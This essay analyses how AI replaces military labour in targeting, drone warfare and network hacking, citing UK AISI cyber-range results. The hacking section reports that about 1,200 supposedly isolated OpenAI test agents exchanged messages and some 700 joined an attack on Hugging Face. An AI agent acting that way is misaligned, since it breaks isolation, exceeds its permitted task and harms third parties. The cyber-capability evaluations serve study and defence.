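The first campaign ended with a ceasefire in April. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final agreement, but it soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the strait. The American strikes in July aimed to force it open (Stewart and Ali, *Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say*, 2026).

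They did not get Iran to give way. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with "no exceptions". CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that at least 19 ships were attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and that oil cost over 30% more than before the war. The White House says the shipping lanes are open, and oil exports from the Gulf have recovered somewhat.

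Iran's demands suggest that its government does not think it has lost the war. It has not published its seven conditions in full, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026) concludes from officials' statements that they include an end to the war on all fronts, the lifting of sanctions and of the American naval blockade, compensation, and guarantees against further attacks.

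The strikes may still have had some political effect. Iran signed the June memorandum after weeks of bombing, although Qatar and Pakistan had mediated and the ceasefire suited both sides. Cooper said the July strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. The Americans have since relied on the blockade, which they say had stopped over $30 billion of Iranian oil exports by 11 November. The blockade could win concessions, but it depends on warships and on how much economic pain each side will tolerate.

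Schelling argued that coercion works only if the victim believes that giving in will stop the harm, which helps to explain why more strikes did not produce a deal. Iran wants guarantees against another attack, but on 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Machine analysts can make a threat more frightening by finding more targets, but they can't make a promise to stop bombing more credible.

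Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. His view fits the results, but governments made the same mistake long before AI, with much larger human staffs. Iran might have refused to yield whether people or machines had drawn up the target lists.

### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

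Goldfarb and Lindsay argued four years before the war that AI would make people more important in combat. They treat machine learning as a way to make predictions, which means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher. As predictions get cheaper, people use more of them, which raises the value of what is needed to make and use them: good data and clear judgement about which outcomes matter.

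Suppose analysts find 100 possible launchers a day, and a tenth of them turn out to be something else. If machines find 1,000 a day with the same error rate, someone has to catch 100 mistakes instead of ten and decide which of the 900 real launchers are worth a missile. Fresh photographs and good decisions become more valuable, even though the analysts who used to search the photographs may have lost their jobs.

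Goldfarb and Lindsay expect these complements, good data and clear goals, to be harder to find in war than in business. An online shop has records of millions of similar purchases and a clear goal of selling more. An army faces an enemy who hides and deceives, and its own leaders may disagree about what they are fighting for. As a result, they predict uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy.

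The war with Iran fits much of this. Outdated data seems to have contributed to the deaths at Minab. By July the hardest question was whether to widen the war, which better detection of launchers could not settle. Vice President JD Vance reportedly opposed widening it.

But these events also fit a simpler theory in which judgement was always important and AI changed little. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, before Maven existed. A better test would be whether headquarters that adopt Maven move experienced people into checking targets and weighing risks. The 20-to-2,000 comparison gives only the total number of staff. It is consistent with the argument, since the judgement of each remaining person can become more valuable even as Maven substitutes for the other 1,980.

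The argument also predates ChatGPT, and AI agents now do more than predict. Palantir's tools let Maven users build their own agents, though CSIS describes only what the tools are for, not how well they plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could schedule a day's air missions in minutes, as parcel companies do with deliveries. With human review, this might take a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 now. Such scheduling is a form of planning, but it needs little judgement about the purpose of the war.

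Harder planning tasks would test the argument more severely. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a warning about a school is credible, order a new satellite picture and take the building off the target list. If agents could do that as reliably as an experienced officer, a state could get some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement by buying chips. METR's time horizons are weak evidence that agents can do this, because they are measured mostly on software tasks.

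Even with very good agents, a government would still have to make some decisions itself. In July 2026, such agents could have given Trump a better forecast of the toll of a bigger war and how Iran might respond. He would still have had to decide how many American deaths to accept for an open strait.

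## Replacing drone operators and soldiers at the front

Drone crews and infantry work within reach of enemy fire, and machines that replace them have to fly, carry things or shoot, whereas a language model can do an analyst's work from a data centre. Most of the evidence on how far machines have replaced drone crews and infantry comes from Ukraine, where both armies struggle to find soldiers and use drones in enormous numbers.

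### The people behind each drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone. The mission needs a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to decide whether to strike. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a Ukrainian section commander describes a basic team of pilot, spotter and technician.

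About 80,000 Ukrainians work in drone operations. Pilots and commanders guess that 25,000 to 40,000 of them are pilots, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Automating every pilot's job would leave 40,000 to 55,000 people in other jobs. If each drone now takes one pilot and two ground crew, and software let one supervisor handle five drones, the number of people per drone would fall only from 3 to 2.2. A larger reduction would require each ground crew to prepare more drones.

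Training an FPV pilot takes close to two months at one Ukrainian army centre, and few students fail. The average graduate in one frontline brigade then flies under a veteran for about three months before handling most missions alone. New recruits also do 51 days of basic training, so a civilian needs more than six months to become a fully useful pilot (Matlack and Gill, 2026, *Teaching the humans in the loop*). Russia trains its heavy-lift drone operators for up to two months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Russia's heavy-lift UAV operators undergo training lasting up to two months*).

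Matlack and Gill report a common estimate that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. They say the estimate came up repeatedly in their interviews but cite only one interview, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure that share.

Each army hunts the other's drone operators. Russia has an elite unit for this, Rubikon, which is the subject of RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025). General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said his forces struck about 10,000 Russian operators' positions in May 2026, according to The Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. Many of those strikes presumably hit antennas, empty dugouts or the same position twice. If every strike had killed a three-person crew, Russia would have lost 30,000 people in a month, from a dedicated drone force that the Institute for the Study of War estimates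 at about 87,000, according to Particle.news' *ISW*. Neither army publishes its losses of operators.

Russia is planning for a much larger drone workforce. Officials expect the country to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Matlack and Gill cite a Russian effort to train 1.5 million operators by the same year. Russia would have less reason to train so many people if it expected machines to replace drone crews soon.

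### From steering aids to drones that choose targets

The simplest automation helps a drone navigate. Ukrainian long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and hills below them with satellite images stored on board (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). CSIS describes such navigation aids, along with automatic target recognition, as routine in Ukraine.

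With guidance in the last stretch, the operator picks a target and the drone steers itself into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine fitted this guidance to FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range "middle strike" drones from 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Some interceptor drones, which attack other drones, have it too. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes one whose operator confirms the target on video from up to two kilometres away and presses a button marked "Intercept". The operator can still control the thrust and set off the explosive.

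The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded the company that makes it. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets in Russia over three months in the summer of 2026, and a defence source said that most of these strikes used AI guidance (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). A Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes. Following a stored route needs much less intelligence than choosing a target, so a drone can fly most of the way without a pilot even if it has little AI on board.

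One person supervising many drones is still mostly a proposal. Richard Drake argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* for an operator who would tell a group of drones to search an area or investigate a track, leave the routes to software, and approve any attack. Ukraine has tested an interceptor that automated 95% of an engagement, from launch to the destruction of a Russian drone, according to its then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. But if somebody still has to sit at the controls for the remaining 5%, the automation reduces the operator's work and may not reduce the number of operators the army needs.

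Russia has come closest to removing the operator. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no equipment that would let an operator control the drone. V2Us have picked their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups, and Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that the V2U was probably fully autonomous. Later that year she co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, which says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". The two judgements may differ only in how they define autonomy, since the later paper's definition requires a drone to take a goal and work out the whole mission.

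Ukrainian policy keeps people in charge of decisions to attack, according to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran.

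### How much the automation has helped

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, who wrote in March 2025 that AI guidance could often cut the number of drones needed to destroy a target from eight or nine to one or two, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). That would raise the hit rate from about 12% to at least 50%. A more modest claim is that a guidance module sold by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law for about $50 leads to up to four times as many successful strikes.

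Official figures imply roughly three drones per target struck, which is between Bondar's two figures. Syrskyi said drone units struck nearly 180,000 verified targets in May 2026, and Ukraine expects to make about seven million drones in 2026, or 580,000 a month. The ratio is only a crude check, because some drones return and fly again, others sit in storage, and Syrskyi has reasons to report a high number of targets.

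A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was still raw and handled moving vehicles badly. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, said Russia had countered jamming more simply by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, and that this worked far better. This method still requires a pilot, so it doesn't replace any labour.

Autonomy could affect training more than crew size. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous systems in 30 minutes to a day. They would still need some of the six months of training to learn to hide, handle explosives and recognise a worthwhile target. But they would no longer have to learn to pilot the drone, which is a very valuable part of the training if the pilot's skill matters as much as Matlack and Gill's interviewees believe.

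A machine pilot that hits no more often than a human only relieves a shortage of pilots. A higher hit rate has a wider benefit, because a unit that needs two drones per target instead of eight can hit four times as many targets with the same airframes, explosives and crews.

### Where the computing happens

The drone itself does most of the computing for flight and target recognition. A data centre could run a much better model, but the drone would have to send video to the data centre, and the jamming that makes automation useful would block the video.

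Gupta and Reddie write that Ukraine is using models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer board about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. At that ratio, 100,000 drones with these boards would carry as much computing power as 7,000 H100s. If all seven million of Ukraine's drones for 2026 had one, they would equal 500,000 H100s, or 3% of the world stock, but most drones carry far less computing power than that board provides. An attack drone also destroys its computer on its first successful flight, whereas a data-centre chip can work for years.

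Russia's production of the V2U shows how little central computing a state needs for this. According to Bondar, Russia plans, under its national AI strategy, to expand the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so the official starting figure equals about 73 H100s, or closer to 1,100 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in supercomputer rankings, which H100s do more slowly.

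Russia also uses technology from countries with more computing power. Bondar says Russian developers adapt open-weight models from Western and Chinese companies. Among 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones, American companies supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory.

Data centres can help train a drone's recognition model before takeoff. Ukraine uses its combat footage to train models that recognise Russian vehicles, artillery and troop movements, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. But even this training may not take many chips. Suppose a small recognition model needs 10 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to learn from it. Showing it a million pictures 100 times each would take 3 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 at 30% utilisation could do in under three hours.

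Six Ukrainian developers built a drone simulator, FPV Battleground, for only about $50,000. Some headquarters use it to rehearse attacks by modelling the objective and trying different strikes. A state with a large stock of chips could have machine pilots fly millions of these rehearsals. But the simulated enemies would need to behave realistically, and FPV Battleground cannot yet model Russian soldiers who shoot back or take cover.

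### The argument of *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie use the word "mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. They think advantage in war increasingly goes to the side that can destroy expensive equipment with cheap equipment. If a drone costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a vehicle costing millions, the attacker can afford to keep fighting much longer than the defender. A small model that makes such a drone more accurate could therefore have more effect than a huge general-purpose model.

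They consider the United States especially vulnerable because it relies on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other costly platforms. An enemy would only need models good enough to find the weak points, not data centres to match America's. Their example is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to recognise radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

The Ukrainian and Russian evidence supports Gupta and Reddie on target recognition, but it doesn't show that large models add nothing elsewhere. They criticise export controls that use computing power as a measure of danger, and say explicitly that they do not consider compute irrelevant. They also make an uneven comparison, between a small model that guides a weapon and a large model that its owner uses for harmless work.

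The best reply is that coordinating drones is the hard problem. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and CSIS argues that such a force would be impossible to control without common software. Ukraine uses a system called Delta, which combines intelligence on one map, tracks whose drone is where, and shares live video. CSIS expects such software eventually to choose targets and weapons for thousands of machines at once, and wants the American version to handle millions of feeds. If each feed took as much computing as a Jetson Orin provides, a million feeds would need a large stock of chips, about 71,000 H100s costing $2.1 billion.

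Delta's history weakens this reply, because organisation seems so far to have mattered more than computing power. Volunteers began Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in eastern Ukraine, then added functions that frontline units asked for. The United States has far more computing power than Ukraine, but CSIS says its military software remains fragmented because each service keeps building its own.

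A large stock of computing power might also speed up updates to drone software. Drake cites a finding by Justin Bronk and Jack Watling that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks as the enemy adapts. Machine programmers might rewrite the software in hours, but they could not replace a radio. Many Ukrainian developers send technicians to the front to gather information and upgrade drones by hand, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

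### What runs short once machines can fly

Ukraine may already be limited more by its supply of drones than by its number of pilots. If 25,000 to 40,000 pilots share 580,000 drones a month, each gets between 15 and 23, or less than one a day. An FPV flight usually takes well under an hour, so many pilots could probably fly more drones than they receive. When *Kyiv Post* asked the section commander what technical advances he needed, he said, "I need more drones." If he is typical, the supply of airframes would also limit machine pilots, as in the worked example.

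But factory output overstates the number of drones ready to fly. Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month, but used an average of just over 200,000 a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Some of the rest presumably went to training or storage, and some may have been faulty or out of date. Matlack and Gill say that a drone built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months, so a state can't safely stockpile drones for years while it waits for enough machine pilots.

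Every attack drone also uses up a battery, motors and explosives. If each of seven million drones carried one kilogram of explosive, Ukraine would need 7,000 tonnes a year. Relying on imported parts can also be a weakness. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* claims that China stopped sending drone components to Ukraine in 2025 to help Russia, and that Ukraine quickly found suppliers elsewhere.

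Defences then destroy many of the drones that fly. On the night of 5 February 2026, Russia launched 328 drones at Ukraine, which said it downed 297. Only 22 hit anything. An attacker with operators for twice as many drones would still need to build the extra drones, and the defender would be building more interceptors in the meantime.

Infantry are harder to replace with machines than drone pilots, and much harder to recruit. Ukraine lets civilians sign contracts that guarantee them a drone job, but in June 2026 it had to offer higher pay and fixed terms of service to attract infantry. *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to figures Fedorov gave in March, about 200,000 soldiers had left their units without permission and 2 million men were evading service. Machine infantry would therefore fill roles that Ukraine has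 been unable to fill by offering wages. Machine pilots would mostly free people who had volunteered to work with drones and might not volunteer for the infantry.

Drones have replaced some infantry in defence. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at most 12 soldiers hold five to 10 kilometres in parts of the front. Drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery cover the gaps. Many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Yet by early October Russia had taken about 380 square miles in 2026 and Ukraine had retaken about 316, a net Ukrainian loss of only about 64 square miles, according to figures from President Volodymyr Zelensky.

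Attacking with so few soldiers is much harder. The deputy commander of a battalion near Pokrovsk told the Associated Press that his unit had half its intended strength and barely enough people to hold its ground. Nick Reynolds of the defence institute RUSI said that without reserves, Ukraine has fewer ways to turn a temporary advantage into a sustained operation. Ukraine has captured at least one Russian position with only drones and ground robots, but holding a position requires recharging and repairing the robots under fire. Russian crews also hunt the robots and their operators, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

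Taras Chmut, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, thinks the main problem is how the army manages its people. Exhaustion, bad training and the lack of a discharge date drive many soldiers to desert. More machines might ease the exhaustion, but they wouldn't fix a badly run brigade.

### Whether drones have changed war

Calcara and four colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones had not made attack easier or close combat obsolete. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where large drones did best against forces that had weak air defences or used them poorly. They saw air warfare as a continuing contest between hiding and finding, in which each side adapts to the other's latest equipment.

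In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Stephen Biddle pointed out that tank losses in Ukraine were not unusually high by the standards of the world wars. In 2022 Ukraine broke through thin Russian defences near Kharkiv, but in 2023 it struggled against deep, well-prepared ones. This pattern fits his older theory that how armies use their forces matters more than their technology.

Both works came before small drones did much of the killing. They now cause around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent. Cheap aircraft also do work that once required an air force. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* compares Ukraine's longer-range drone campaign to air interdiction (attacks on supplies and reinforcements before they reach the front). Calcara and colleagues doubted that drones would help weaker states catch up with stronger ones, but Ukraine's experience is evidence against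 that view.

The share of casualties caused by drones doesn't show whether they decide wars. Artillery caused most of the casualties in the First World War, yet the western front hardly moved for years. RUSI analyst Bob Tollast said that drones can give defenders a "decisive advantage" by exposing whatever moves. That would explain why little ground changes hands in a bloody war. Armies have also continued to compete at hiding from and finding each other, with jamming, fibre-optic cables, self-steering drones and interceptors following one another within a few years.

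Drones have not replaced older weapons either. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* describes a shift from massed firepower to large numbers of accurate strikes, but concludes that such strikes can't meet all of Russia's needs. Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* reports that Ukraine still wants artillery shells with enough range to be fired from outside the zone drones patrol.

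Attrition may eventually decide the war, even without a breakthrough. Syrskyi claimed that Ukrainian drones eliminated 12,500 more Russian soldiers than Russia recruited between January and May 2026. Even if that is true, the net loss would be less than 2% of the roughly 700,000 troops that Putin says are fighting in Ukraine.

### The American attempt to buy mass

The United States is trying to acquire drones in numbers closer to Ukraine's. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the administration requested about $54 billion for 2027.

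Less than a third of this money would buy drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a $53.6 billion request for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, which is presumably the same money:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
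| Software and systems that let drones work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

$16.9 billion would buy about 3.4 million drones at an assumed $5,000 each, half the number Ukraine expects to make in 2026. The whole request is nearly twice what the Pentagon wants for its AI Arsenal of chips and data centres.

On 14 October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought about $50 billion more as a one-off investment in autonomous and robotic systems. He spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones in 2026 and millions in later years. Oliverio notes that this money is separate from the budget request and might not all go to drones.

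Of these sums, Congress had approved only the original $225 million when Hegseth spoke. The $50 billion depended on reconciliation, which already looked unlikely.

Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must pass a law to create such a command, but the officials in charge say that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if it does not.

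They call the effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Vincent points out that France won the Hundred Years' War. The longbow is also an odd symbol for machines that replace skilled labour, because archers needed years of practice to use it well.

China is the obvious rival in drone production, but it doesn't publish its military output, so outsiders can't reliably compare the totals. Its civilian industry gives it a strong position. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and Ukraine's army still trains pilots on its Mavic. Converting factories from camera drones to weapons would take time, but China already has the supplier base and workforce that the Pentagon is asking Congress to help build. The United States may therefore find it harder than China to replace 10,000 drones lost in a day,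 even with seven times as much AI compute.

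## Replacing skilled hackers

The claim that chips give a military advantage fits hacking better than it fits targeting or drone warfare. An attack on a computer network uses up no airframes or warheads and needs little hardware beyond computers, but skilled hackers are scarce. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, reported in *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) that training for advanced cyber roles can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per person. US Cyber Command's main force has only about 6,000 people, many of whom defend American networks. A state that wants ten times as many expert hackers can't hire them this year at any wage, so machine hackers could give it a capability it could not previously buy.

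### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published the most detailed series of tests of machine hackers. AISI uses short tasks that each test one skill, and "ranges", which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

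In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of the short tasks AISI rates as expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

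In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Like METR, AISI measures time horizons, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. These estimates are unreliable for long horizons because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

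AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

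According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours. With GPT-6 Astra it cost $429 and lasted 42.6 hours. Both had a head start because a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield, though without passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks.

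### What a larger budget buys

Using more tokens on a hacking task raises the chance of success, but with sharply diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

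On that slope, America's sevenfold lead over China in AI compute would give it an advantage of about 15 percentage points on each task, if both countries ran the same model and spread all their chips over the same number of tasks. That advantage would be useful, but much smaller than sevenfold.

A model given too few tokens may fail entirely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models reliably complete tasks that would take a person about 14 hours, up from about two. The tokens needed rise nearly in proportion to the time a person would take, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of about $2.30 per million tokens, each billion would cost about $2,300, which almost any state could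 afford.

Tests have not found the point at which using more tokens stops improving results on short hacking tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, however, Mythos Preview levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens, with a high but imperfect average.

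More inference compute is a poor substitute for a better model. For AI tasks in general, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed Zero Energy when AISI ran extra attempts, which suggests that more inference compute can't close some gaps.

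If a model can do the job, computing power would rarely limit attacks on known targets. At $168 each, attacks on 100,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17 million, roughly the price of four Patriot interceptors. They would use 7.3 trillion tokens, which the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could process in about half a day under ideal conditions, or in under six days at a tenth of the efficiency. China could easily do the same. A bigger stock would matter more for searching the world's software for unknown flaws, because that work is endless.

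### Whether more copies find more

Suppose a model breaks into 30% of networks when it tries each one once. If every attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten copies attacking the same network gets in. But if the model always succeeds against 30% of networks and never against the others, ten copies would do no better than one.

AISI's results suggest that more attempts help in some cases but may not in others. Mythos Preview sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded on the same range, so trying again helped. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, and another hundred copies might well have failed too.

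When an attempt goes badly, starting afresh can work better than continuing. AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success falls as the budget for each attempt rises, then climbs again as the model uses tokens on attempts it has already ruined. But splitting a fixed budget among many short attempts can leave each with too little to finish a long attack. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as a hacker does. They tested it on software, mathematics and other problems, so its value in hacking is less certain.

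None of these tests measures how many different flaws a thousand copies of a model would find in the same program. Copies of one model probably miss many of the same flaws. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A state might therefore find more flaws by running several different models than by adding copies of the best one.

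Copies can also share what they learn. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident shows that machine hackers can coordinate in large numbers, but it doesn't show that 700 agents achieved more than 70 would have.

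### Defenders can run the same search

A defender can use the same models to find and fix flaws before an attacker can exploit them. The defender can also read the private source code, test the real system openly and continue after setting off an alarm, while an outsider has to break in first and usually has to avoid detection.

Zero Energy is evidence that machines can help defenders as well as attackers. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target. AISI's own review had missed the configuration mistake. A company with the same network could have found these weaknesses for $168 and then fixed them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar effort, in which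 AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in its own cloud platform.

While attacking a browser component in an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two flaws that the component's maintainers did not know about. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it is reporting both to them. If the maintainers fix the flaws and users install the update, the attack will stop working for everyone, including any hostile state that found it independently.

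A defender benefits from missing the same flaws as the attacker. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 60 of them. If their searches are independent, the defender will find about 36 of the attacker's 60, leaving about 24 that the attacker can use. If both run the same model and it always finds the same 60, the defender can remove every flaw the attacker knows about.

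This works only if the defender fixes the flaws before an attacker uses them, and fixing a flaw is often harder than finding it. The fix has to be written, checked to make sure it breaks nothing else and installed on every affected machine. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) describes an American weapons programme that had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Machine programmers could write many of the fixes, but a warship would still have to come off patrol to have them installed. For such systems, the time available for repairs may be what limits the defender most.

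Defenders also need permission to use the best models. Developers restrict dangerous cyber requests, which can also block people protecting a network. OpenAI's strongest results for Astra come from a special access tier, not from its default version. A government can negotiate such access for its security teams, but a small hospital or a parts supplier may have to wait. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the July attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

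### How soon rivals catch up

The gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

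GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and probably more than seven months behind on long attacks, because on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the leading model even then. But an attempt on the range cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models they roughly matched.

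Kimi K3, another Chinese model, arrived in the same month and finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did it. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a much wider gap when models had to turn 41 known browser flaws into complete attacks. The best American models managed 20 on average, and Kimi K3 managed none.

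The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A state with few chips could then run AI hackers of the kind that only leading American companies have today. A state or company with a better model gets a head start of some months, which it can use to attack others or fix its own systems. An organisation that takes a year to install fixes would waste all of that time. The NCSC advises fixing flaws in internet-facing systems within hours.

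### Why a simulated company is not a military network

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no staff watching for intruders, no cloud services and no real users, and some of Windows' built-in protections were off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided.

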